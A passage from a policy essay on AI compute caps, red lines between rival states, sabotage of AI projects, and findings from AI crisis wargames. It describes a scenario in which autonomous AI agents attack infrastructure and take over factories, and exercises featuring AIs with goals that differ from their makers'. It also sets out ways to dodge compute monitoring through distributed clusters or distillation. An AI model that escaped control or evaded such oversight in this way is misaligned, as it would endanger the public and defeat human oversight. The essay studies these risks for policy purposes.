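That law was the first of its kind in any US state, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's law closely follows it and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). If a Chinese ministry heard that an American company had passed 10²⁶ FLOP, it would therefore learn mainly that the company had to file documents.

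California may soon go further. In November 2026 it released recommendations that would let the state order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its successor without human input. But the announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), does not tie either power to the size of a training run.

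The dispute over the federal bill shows how quickly a threshold can become outdated. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft would treat any model above 10²⁵ FLOP as a frontier system. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, says that Anthropic wrote the draft and objects that the threshold would burden small companies. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first publicly known model to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted 33 such models from 12 developers. The leading models now use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

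### MIRI's cap

Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted an agreement that would stop large training runs rather than just require developers to report them. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a million dollars' worth of training. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and get them approved in advance, and inspectors could pause them. Post-training, the further training of a model after its main run, would have a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, including larger ones.

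In 2025, models somewhat behind the frontier, such as DeepSeek-R1, had already used four or five times as much computing as the ceiling allows. If Sacks's figure is right, the leading models of late 2026 used about a thousand times as much. MIRI chose a low number because nobody knows how much computing a superintelligence would need, and it calls even 10²⁴ a gamble.

To enforce the cap, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the cap, but only a little over a week to reach the size at which developers must declare a run. MIRI doubts that anyone could reliably detect such small clusters.

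This threshold is the most likely in the table to produce a confrontation between states. Scher and colleagues envisage sanctions against countries that refuse to cooperate and, if necessary, action to disrupt those countries' projects. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt such an agreement.

### What the number misses

The halving of the training run in the earlier example corresponds to less than a year of ordinary progress. MIRI cites a 2024 estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold every year, and thinks the recent trend is much faster. At the threefold rate, an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 10²⁵ in about two years and 10²⁴ in about four. A state could respect a fixed cap and still build everything the cap was supposed to prevent. The cap would then fail MIRI's first condition for a red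 line, that nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing it.

MIRI's draft agreement therefore also restricts research into better training methods. This brings back much of the problem that counting chips was meant to avoid, because a better algorithm may exist only in a few people's heads and is harder for inspectors to find than a data centre. The draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to discover such algorithms. A reader who commented on MIRI's explanation of the thresholds thought 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. One H100 could do that much computation in a little over a day. The guess is extreme, but if it were anywhere near right, no cap on training compute could be enforced.

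The main training run is also only part of the computing behind a model's performance. Developers can improve a model through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training rewards its successes. They can also let it reason for longer, or run many copies on the same problem. California and New York count later training towards their thresholds, but not the computing used to run the finished model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that experts disagree about what to count. Two governments could therefore announce the same limit of 10²⁵ FLOP but count different computing towards it.

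In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the share of each company's computing that goes to making AI more capable, rather than the size of a single training run. Each company would log what all its chips do. In their illustration, the share falls from 66% to 20%. This limit covers computing that a cap on individual runs would miss, but somebody has to decide which research counts as making AI more capable. Dean and Larsen concede that companies could cheat the basic version and argue that stricter audits could keep the error to about 6%. Even with perfect audits, there is no more reason to stop at 20% than at 15% or 25%.

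A developer can also save computing by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Willkie (2025), New York's original bill defined frontier models to include those made by distillation as well as those above 10²⁶ FLOP. The amended definition in the New York State Senate's text no longer mentions distillation.

This omission matters more between rival countries than within New York. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, partly because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil. If so, the size of a Chinese training run understates the computing behind the model, because an American company did some of it.

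Finally, a developer can spread a run over many sites. The total number of operations doesn't depend on where they take place, so 63 clusters of 16 H100s could in principle reach MIRI's ceiling in under twelve days, though slow connections between them would make the real run take longer. The run as a whole would break the agreement, but each cluster would be small enough to escape the rule on unmonitored chips, and an outsider who found several of them would still have to show that they were training the same model.

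### Could a round number become a focal point?

Schelling's theory gives little support for drawing a line at a particular quantity. A training run of 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP is no more dangerous than one of 0.99 × 10²⁵. His objection to "some nuclears" applies equally to a limit on training compute.

But he also thought that an arbitrary line such as the 38th parallel could hold if nothing better was available. A compute threshold likewise does not have to track danger exactly to coordinate expectations. People who work on AI tend to discuss training compute in powers of ten, so a player in Schelling's prize game would be far more likely to write 10²⁵ than 3.7 × 10²⁵. That habit narrows the possible limits to a handful.

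Even a handful of possible thresholds may be too many for two governments to settle on the same one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* compares proposals for an international cap that range from 10²¹ FLOP, in Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), to 10²⁵, from the campaign group PauseAI. Others chose 10²³ and 10²⁴. The highest cap is ten thousand times the lowest, although all the proposers wanted to restrain dangerous AI. They were looking for the best number, not trying to match one another, so the spread probably exaggerates how far apart two governments would be if they were trying to choose the same line.

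Legislation has narrowed the choice somewhat. In the United States, 10²⁶ appeared in the 2023 executive order, in SB 1047 (a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024), and later in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 1047 also lists a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuned versions of models already above the main threshold, but SB 53 dropped it. If officials had to guess a limit now, an American would probably say 10²⁶ and a European 10²⁵.

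SB 53 also encourages convergence by requiring California's Department of Technology, from 2027, to review the definition of a frontier model every year and consider the thresholds used in federal law and international standards. The department must favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. These criteria would also suit a clear line between countries very well.

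But the review is meant to keep the definition up to date, which may mean changing the number. MIRI's thresholds are adjustable for the same reason, whereas the 38th parallel never moved. A fixed compute threshold will become steadily less relevant to danger as algorithms improve, but if a government changes its threshold often, its rivals have little reason to expect the current number to hold during a crisis.

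The legal thresholds also lack a shared history. The United States and the Soviet Union had both used the 38th parallel to divide Korea in 1945. California and New York chose 10²⁶ for their own companies, and China had no part in the choice. Developers have since passed that threshold and faced only regulatory duties. That does not rule the number out as a line, since armies had crossed the 38th parallel too. But companies that now train at 10²⁷ would have to return to runs a tenth of the size, and the state laws give a foreign government no reason to expect that. A round number could help allied regulators who have time to compare definitions, but it is unlikely to stop two rivals who have not agreed on it beforehand.

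### Would a ban be clearer than a cap?

A ban on all AI training would set the limit at zero, as "no nuclear weapons" does, but it would also cover spam filters and students' projects. A ban on only "large" runs would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to define "large" with a number. MIRI's agreement is a ban of this kind, and MIRI put even the monitoring threshold high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

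Governments could avoid choosing a number by banning any training run larger than the largest so far. The existing record is unique, and neither side would have to give up a model it already had. But developers often keep the size of their runs secret, so the two governments might disagree about what the record was. Better algorithms would also allow AI to keep improving without larger runs.

A more promising ban would stop all new training in large data centres but let them continue to run existing models. Training a model differs in kind from running one, and a government could announce that it had stopped training without giving its rival a figure to dispute. Monitoring in Scher and colleagues' plan starts with the same distinction. But the same chips do both jobs, and during reinforcement learning a model also produces huge numbers of answers, much as it does for customers. Inspectors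 with access to the chips might be able to tell which was happening, but satellite images would not show it.

Governments would also face constant pressure to make exceptions to such a ban. MIRI's draft leaves room for them for safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Each is sensible, but any exception changes "no training" into "some training", and governments would then have to decide what else qualified. A temporary halt with no exceptions would be easier for a rival to recognise, and governments might tolerate it for a few weeks. But it would still work only if inspectors already knew where the chips were when the crisis began.

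## Which acts between states would still count as clear lines?

Capability milestones and compute caps are both attempts to draw a line for the provocation, a rival's progress in AI, rather than for the response. A government may be unable to say when a rival's research becomes intolerable and still know that bombing the laboratory would be an act of war.

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that governments treat AI training as normal and legitimate, but would regard missiles fired at a data centre as "beyond the pale". In a nuclear crisis, the attacker has to cross the line first, and the victim retaliates. In the kind of crisis that MAIM describes, the developer can keep training models without crossing any line that both sides recognise, so its rival must either accept the result or be the first to do something drastic.

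### MAIM's ladder of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses on a ladder like Kahn's but much shorter. It runs from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments would be less likely to misread each other if they clarified this ladder in advance.

Espionage is already routine, so it crosses no new line. Sabotage changes things rather than just copying them, though a victim may struggle to tell it from espionage. Theft can also hurt a developer as much as sabotage does. A reader commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay pointed out that stealing a model is arguably an attack on the rival's project, because it shrinks the rival's lead.

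Covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data, may go unnoticed, and a victim may suspect sabotage that never took place. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that China could claim, even falsely, to have hidden malicious code in American models, and that this might stop the US government from trusting them with military work. A false claim could therefore do much of the damage of real sabotage, and the victim couldn't be sure whether any sabotage had taken place.

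An open cyberattack has obvious effects, such as the failure of a cooling system or a nearby power plant. But everyone may see that the power has failed without knowing that hackers caused it, and the victim may know that hackers did it without knowing which country they worked for. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to make it even harder to identify the attacker, because it could imitate the coding style of another country's hackers.

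A bombing is easy to tell from a computer failure, but the attacker does not have to admit to it. Delaney's list of possible attacks includes hiring local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or blow up a data centre, and frequently assassinating leading AI researchers. Delaney ranks both below a missile strike. On MAIM's ladder, states give up secrecy before they turn to explosives, but a state can use explosives in secret or hack openly. Two governments could reasonably disagree about which is worse.

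At the top of the ladder, states attack targets unrelated to AI. This distinction is less clear than it sounds, because a single power station may supply a data centre, a city and an air base. Delaney warns that an attack on AI infrastructure may therefore look more escalatory than the attacker intended. Building data centres in remote places, which Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss, would reduce that danger.

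### Five possible lines

Five breaks in this range of acts might work as clear lines. The table applies the four tests drawn from Schelling's examples.

| Break | Discrete? | Unique? | Can both sides recognise it? | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From covert to open action | Partly, since suspicion grows by degrees | No, since "open" can mean noticed, traced or admitted | Sometimes | Long, but informal |
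| From code to explosives | Yes, unless code starts a fire | Mostly | They can see the blast, but not always the culprit | Strong between nuclear powers, weaker for data centres since March 2026 |
| Physical attack across a rival's border | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they know who attacked | Strong |
| First deaths | Yes | Partly, since deaths may be direct or indirect | They can see the deaths, but not whether anyone intended them | Mixed |
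| First nuclear use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strongest, with no use in war since 1945 |

Secrecy can limit a conflict even when both governments know what is going on. Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft in the Korean War, and Washington knew but kept quiet. But an attacker can't keep an operation covert on its own, because the victim can publish the evidence at any time.

A national border is a better line, but it restrains only physical force, since hackers cross borders every day. It also protects only what lies inside it, and American companies are building some very valuable data centers abroad. The Stargate campus planned for Abu Dhabi would be the largest AI facility outside the United States, according to Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*.

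Governments sometimes treat the first deaths as a distinct step. After Iran shot down an unmanned American surveillance aircraft in June 2019, President Trump called off an air strike because, he said, it would have killed about 150 people. But an attacker can cross this line by accident, for example if a cyberattack meant to cut the power to a data centre also cuts it to a hospital.

First nuclear use passes every test, even in an unusual case that Delaney describes. A nuclear weapon detonated high above the United States would damage electronics across much of the country and could set AI development back by years, although the blast itself might kill nobody on the ground. Schelling's argument suggests that the United States would still see this as a nuclear attack, even if the attacker hoped otherwise, because "no nuclear weapons" needs no explanation, unlike "none except at high altitude".

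### Strikes on data centres

"No physical attacks on commercial data centres" seems a less promising separate line than it might have before 2026. On 1 March that year, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon said that a drone landing near a site in Bahrain had damaged it too, according to Fortune (2026). Banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting such sites.

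Iran's enemies seem to have crossed the same line within days. A missile hit a state-run bank's data centre in Tehran on 11 March. A researcher at Georgia Tech writes that American or Israeli forces apparently fired it. SMEX, a digital-rights group, cites reports of strikes on at least two data centres in the city.

There is little sign that either side saw these attacks as a separate stage of the war. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain. The Georgia Tech researcher counts four that struck data centres, a small share of those that hit civilian targets such as airports and hotels. Data centres are large, fragile and poorly defended, so Iran may have hit them simply because they were easy targets.

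Lawyers also disagree about whether attacking such buildings is legal. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls the Iranian strikes likely war crimes, while scholars cited by The Intercept (2026) argue that military use of a cloud service can make its data centres lawful targets. An attacker can nearly always claim such use. Kahn reports that the US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including its use of Anthropic's Claude for intelligence, but it isn't publicly known whether these buildings were used for that work.

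Iran later made data centres targets of threats and retaliation. In April, it threatened to destroy the Stargate site in Abu Dhabi if the United States attacked Iranian power plants, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens ‘complete and utter annihilation’ of OpenAI's $30B Stargate*. In July, weeks after a ceasefire, Iranian state media said that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's site in Bahrain in response to alleged American strikes on an unfinished nuclear plant. *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (Morales, 2026) reports that Amazon had moved its operations out in April, so the strike may have mattered more as a message than for its damage.

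The earlier strikes did lasting harm. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that six months later Amazon gave up on recovering data stored only in one of its three UAE zones, and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Victims can usually repair a hacked network much sooner, which gives governments another reason to see bombing as different from hacking.

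The Gulf strikes are a limited precedent for an AI crisis. Iran has no nuclear weapons and was already fighting an open war. It hit American companies' buildings in other countries, and it was not trying to stop anyone from training a model. The strikes are good evidence that states already bombing each other will also bomb data centres, but not that a nuclear power would start a war by bombing one. They make it harder to argue that data centres are specially exempt from attack, so restraint would have to come from the older lines against using open force on a rival's soil.

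### Would anyone carry out the threat?

The clearer a line is, the harder it is to believe a state that threatens to cross it. Mazarr, restating an essay he wrote with RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, says MAIM's basic threat "just isn't credible". Neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Even a single missile would be dangerous, because China's main intercontinental missiles, such as the DF-41, carry nuclear warheads, and an American commander who saw one coming would have little reason to assume that this one didn't.

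Wildeford and Delaney add that the victim can deter the attacker too. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders planning even a hacking campaign would have to consider the risk of nuclear war. The gain would also be uncertain, because the United States could rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that advanced AI projects are much easier to disrupt, partly because the chip supply chain is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. The two sides may be imagining different goals for the attacker. Delaying one training run might require damaging only a few buildings, but keeping a rival from ever building superintelligence would require hitting far more of them, repeatedly.

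Hendrycks and Khoja also expect norms to change. If governments come to see a bid for superintelligence as an act of war, they will see sabotage as self-defence. That might make MAIM's threats more credible. But governments that accept AI progress as a reason to fire missiles will have weakened a fairly clear line on state action in order to enforce a vague one on research.

The RAND essay argues, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its AI project, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that escalating sabotage would still slow a determined state down and force it to spend money on protection. This is a good argument for using sabotage to delay a rival, but a weaker one for using the threat of sabotage to deter it. To deter a state that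 is willing to risk its project, the attacker has to threaten something worse than losing it, which probably means crossing one of the old lines. The threats at the bottom of MAIM's escalation ladder are therefore the most believable but deter the least.

### How the old lines could fail

A government that expects permanent defeat may knowingly cross a clear line, as the American players did in the Cold War games when their armies were losing. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

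Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell contemplated a preventive attack on the Soviet Union before it had nuclear weapons, and that American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s. The United States attacked neither country. This is only partly reassuring, because the United States kept its own arsenal while its rivals built theirs, so it never had to expect that they could disarm it. A state that thought superintelligence would neutralise its nuclear deterrent would have less to lose by fighting.

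Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, Delaney puts the chance at about 60% that China would carry out attacks, of any severity, that delay American AI by at least six months. Delaney also gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down, which makes the chance of the whole sequence about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, and Delaney expects the likelihood of attack to fall sharply from cyberattacks to missiles and nuclear weapons. If the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, Delaney writes, attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish.

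A conflict can also escalate without crossing any of the old lines. Suppose each act of covert sabotage sets a laboratory back three weeks. Nine such acts would delay it by more than six months without an explosion, a death or an open attack. The saboteur is using salami tactics, just as the developer may be. The victim must then accept the delays or be the first to do something more drastic, which is the same choice its rival faced at the start.

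### A crisis over two data centres

In a hypothetical case, Chinese intelligence officers conclude that an American company has handed nearly all its research to AI. The company is training its next model in Texas and has a second large site in the Gulf. In the first month, Chinese spies copy its research notes and an early version of the model. Over the next three months, hackers corrupt the training run four times, and the engineers blame faulty chips until they find the intruders' code. Meanwhile, American hackers do the same to a laboratory in Hangzhou. Each government has good evidence against the other but keeps it secret. None of the old lines has restrained either side, and both projects have lost months.

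The company then moves its training to computers that the hackers can't reach, and Beijing considers a missile strike on the Texas site. The strike would openly use explosives on American soil, probably kill people, and look like the start of a nuclear attack. Chinese leaders would know how Washington would see this even without an agreement, so the Cold War lines would still strongly restrain them.

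Beijing's other options are less obviously forbidden. Its hackers could shut down the local power grid, which would stop the training but might also kill people in a Texas heatwave, and Beijing might learn about the deaths only from the news. It could pay local criminals to burn down a substation, which would be a physical attack on American soil but would leave Washington without proof of who was responsible. Or it could send drones against the Gulf site at night, when few people were there. Chinese officials might consider this a limited step, since it would spare American territory and Iran had already done something similar. American officials might consider it an attack on the United States, since it would have destroyed billions of dollars' worth of American chips and perhaps killed some Americans.

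## What have players done in AI crisis exercises?

In the past few years, hundreds of people have played through AI crises in the roles of American officials, Chinese leaders or heads of AI companies. The organisers mostly wanted to teach players about the risks or find gaps in a government's preparations, not to test theories of limited war. But a player who must choose between waiting, sabotage and bombing needs some idea of what would justify each, so these exercises give an early indication of whether any clear line guides the choice.

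### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND's main series is called Day After AGI. According to Rich Girven of RAND, the team had run 52 sessions by October 2025, using nine scenarios and totaling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that is an average of 13 or 14 players.

AI crisis exercises use a format that is much older than their subject. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes an exercise that RAND ran six times in the first half of 1995, in which the United States and its allies are at war with Iran. It traces the method to earlier studies of nuclear proliferation. In most of today's published runs, the players act as the US president's most senior national security advisers, and nobody plays China. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. The players read intelligence about a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, discuss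 what to do and recommend a course to the president. In a second turn they learn how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and recommend again.

Notetakers listen for the questions that players' decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans they wanted already written. The published reports are therefore much more informative about what players thought the government lacked than about how far they would have gone.

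Two Moonshots is the scenario closest to MAIM. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of it. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Girven instead says that China announces the programme. The difference would matter in a real crisis, because both governments would know about an announcement, but only one might know what its spies had found. In the second turn, a leading American company asks the government for help after passing a performance threshold that it claims is AGI.

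Players therefore faced a capability milestone twice, first as a rival's goal and then as a company's claim. Neither version made it clear when to act. Players first wanted to know whether the technical claims were true. Their recommendations then depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what each of them meant by AGI. Hendrycks and Khoja had dismissed the term as too vague to base a threat on, and the exercise supports their view, since even players with the same briefing, serving the same government, did not all use it the same way.

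Players' recommendations depended more on what they expected AGI to do than on whether anyone had reached it. Those who thought the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about dangers to humanity recommended slowing China down or speeding up American work, while those who worried more about safety were prepared to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. If advisers in one room can respond so differently to the same milestone, a foreign government would have little chance of predicting the response.

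In their summary of the findings, Predd and colleagues mention no red line for the Chinese programme and no point at which players would have ordered sabotage. Players may have discussed both without the notetakers recording it, since the notetakers were looking for other things.

Thresholds do come up by name in a later scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. One of the main questions on which players' recommendations depended was "what the escalation and deterrence thresholds might be". So players thought thresholds mattered but did not take them as given. The summary does not answer this question or report where any player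 would have put a threshold.

### Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail a third scenario, which RAND ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories.

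The first attack had already crossed two of the old lines by doing physical damage on American soil and killing people. But players could not choose a response until they knew who was responsible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If an AI had acted alone, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. They saw these responses as incompatible because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

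In Schelling's examples it is usually clear who crossed a line, because people can tell whose army has crossed a river. In Robot Insurgency everyone could see that something had crossed a line, but the players could not tell from this whether to prepare for war with China or cooperate with it. They did find some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, all of them defensive, such as better protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

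Uncertainty did not always make players cautious. They also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive responses and towards preventive action, even if that action was disruptive.

The RAND players talked of an act of war, whereas American teams in the Naval War College games did not respond to large cyberattacks even when they knew who was responsible. The deaths in Los Angeles may explain the difference, although some attacks in the earlier games were also extremely destructive. A simpler explanation is that the RAND players were speaking hypothetically. They learned in the second turn that an AI was responsible, so they never had to decide what to do about a confirmed Chinese attack.

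In the second turn, players in all four runs said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital, and they wished that the two governments had already set up a private channel for discussing rogue AI. This supports the idea that an escaped model would work better as a shared alarm than as a limit between rivals. However, players knew from the scenario that the AI had acted alone. In a real crisis, a government that had launched such an attack would have a strong reason to blame a runaway AI, and its rival would know that. Players also wanted to find out who had built or owned the agents and whether the attack was an accident, so other governments might still treat a government that lost control of a model as the attacker.

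The players' ideas for fighting back ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic-pulse weapons. Smith and colleagues do not record whether anyone meant a nuclear weapon, or whose territory it would have affected. If they did, they were considering crossing the strongest line available to them against an enemy that was not a state, and it would be useful to know whether anyone objected. The players said they wanted rules of engagement for this new kind of enemy. Such rules set out in advance what a country's forces may do and when, so this is the closest the players came to asking for a line, though they did not draft one.

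Girven expected a separate report on another scenario, Cyber Surprise. If its players had to respond to a state, its results would be useful to compare with those from Robot Insurgency.

### Intelligence Rising

In RAND's exercises, players advise one government and face no opponent. In Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers in Cambridge and Oxford began developing in 2018, players compete with each other. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the game's three senior facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. The games lasted between four and five hours on average.

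Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two others play AI companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. Every team chooses two policies and allocates its research capacity without knowing the others' choices. Teams can also keep their choices secret. The facilitator then works out what happens. The teams advance through numbered levels of AI towards "radically transformative AI", a system roughly equivalent to AGI with effects on society as large as those of farming or the steam engine.

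Players spied constantly, and the theft of models or research secrets was one of the most common events in all the games. Teams also sabotaged each other's research. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that many players seemed to think cyber operations broke fewer norms than military force. Armed force usually played no major part until the last stage. The main exception was Taiwan, which China invaded in around a third of the most recent games to take control of its chip factories.

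The distinction between code and explosives therefore seems to have shaped much of the play, as it did in the cyber games with human players. Although teams treated cyber operations as permissible, building up cyber power could destabilise the game more than building up military power. The facilitators suggest this was because teams could do it in secret. Late in the game, a successful theft could bring a trailing team almost level with the leader, and the contest could then change within a single turn.

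Players also based decisions on the arrival of transformative AI, but they treated it as a signal to attack rather than a place to stop. In "quite a few games", the side that was behind attacked to keep the leader from developing it. In one typical case, China and Tencent learned that Alphabet was close and jointly tried to disrupt its research or steal the result. Some games ended in military conflict, and in a few of them players used nuclear weapons. The facilitators say running the game has made them much more worried about a direct war over AI. They expect the side in second place to feel justified in attacking if it sees its rival's deployment as a threat to its existence.

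This is close to Mazarr's fear that a single, profound threshold could show a rival when to strike. The game gives players such a threshold, but the real world may not. The game's levels are numbered, so players know which step comes next and which is last. The rules make the milestone discrete and unique, in Schelling's terms, and players need spies only to find out how close a secret project is. The attacks are therefore better evidence of what players would do if a clear milestone existed than of whether governments will ever see one.

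The game's design may also encourage late attacks. As in SIGNAL, players don't face the consequences of what they do on the last turn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly zero-sum and don't report separate results for games in which players did not know the end was near.

Agreements did not restrain players much. In the few games where teams agreed to slow AI down or develop it together, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply or cheat. Cheating was harder when teams had put more effort into verification, but at least one team with large research resources usually tried to cheat. When governments negotiated under time pressure near the end of a game, they usually failed to find terms that satisfied both sides. If they did sign an agreement, the game often ended with defections and a cyber or military conflict.

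Teams did not stop at limits of their own either. In almost all of the 43 games, the facilitator gave the team about to deploy transformative AI an explicit chance to wait because of safety concerns. No team took it, even though many players knew a lot about the dangers of AI and some worked on them. This is one of the few places in the AI exercises where we know both how often players faced a choice and what they chose. The choice was not about escalation between states, but the result suggests that knowing about a danger is not enough to make players stop when they expect a rival to carry on.

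Most of the other findings come without numbers. The facilitators relied heavily on memory and completed a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They also designed the game, decided the results of players' actions and wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that this may have steered the stories. When they write that something happened "often", players may have kept choosing it, or the facilitators may have kept ruling that it worked.

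### The AI Futures exercise

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, runs an exercise about the last months before superintelligence. Players take the parts of governments, companies and other groups, and somebody plays the AIs, whose goals may differ from those of their makers. *AI 2027*, the project's scenario of how superintelligence might arrive, drew on roughly 25 tabletop exercises, according to a teaching guide to the scenario.

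MIRI's critique of MAIM reports that in this exercise and in another game, Superintelligence Rising, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly. Each side slowed the other down, but both kept going. The critique's author, who had seen or played both games, calls this dynamic stable and had not yet encountered a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development.

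This is modest evidence that covert sabotage need not lead quickly to war. It fits the cyber games, in which victims often tolerated network attacks. It also counts against MAIM. The author admits that the sample is limited but gives no counts, so readers can't tell how many of the games stayed covert.

Secret sabotage alone also doesn't show whether players were observing a limit. They may have avoided open force because they thought it would cross a line, or because secret sabotage took little effort and seemed to be working well enough. When sabotage stops working, only players who respect the line should hesitate before a missile strike. The endgame attacks in Intelligence Rising suggest that many players don't respect such a line, at least when they are about to lose.

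Players of the AI Futures exercise have also used force. In one game, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan more important, because a month of its chip production was now larger relative to the computing power that remained. A government planning a single limited strike would have to consider whether its rival would see the chip factories as the next target.

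### Why these records can't yet be compared with Pauly's

Pauly could count what players did in 26 games because the games shared one act that everybody recognised, the use of a nuclear weapon. The AI exercises have no equivalent act. A researcher could count games in which a team stole a model, sabotaged a training run or bombed a data centre, but these are different acts, and nobody has shown that players consider any of them the important one.

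RAND's exercises had no opposing team, which makes the comparison harder still. A team playing alone can't find out whether its rival would notice a limit or interpret it in the same way. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. If the Americans had played alone, the notes would presumably have recorded successful restraint.

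The players also differ greatly between runs. The table lists who took part in the four runs of Robot Insurgency, according to Smith and colleagues.

| Run | Current or former senior officials | Current or former government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Analysts from RAND and elsewhere made up 33 of the 50 players. They filled all but one of the seats in the third run and none in the fourth. Stanford undergraduates were much less cautious than officials in the Cold War games, so it would be useful to compare these runs. But Smith and colleagues mostly describe what players did across all four runs together, so we can't tell whether the senior officials would have gone further or less far than the junior analysts.

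Half of the 38 Intelligence Rising games held outside conferences were for university courses, other training courses or student groups. The five conference games all took place within the effective altruism community, whose members tend to worry more about AI risk than most people. Their expertise may make their moves more realistic, but it also means many had read the same arguments about how a race to AGI would end.

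More senior players have begun to take part, and they are closer to the people who would make the decisions in a real crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each of which put 15 to 20 senior officials in the role of cabinet ministers. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July 2026 game about Taiwan in which members of the US House of Representatives considered how to respond to AI-enabled Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure.

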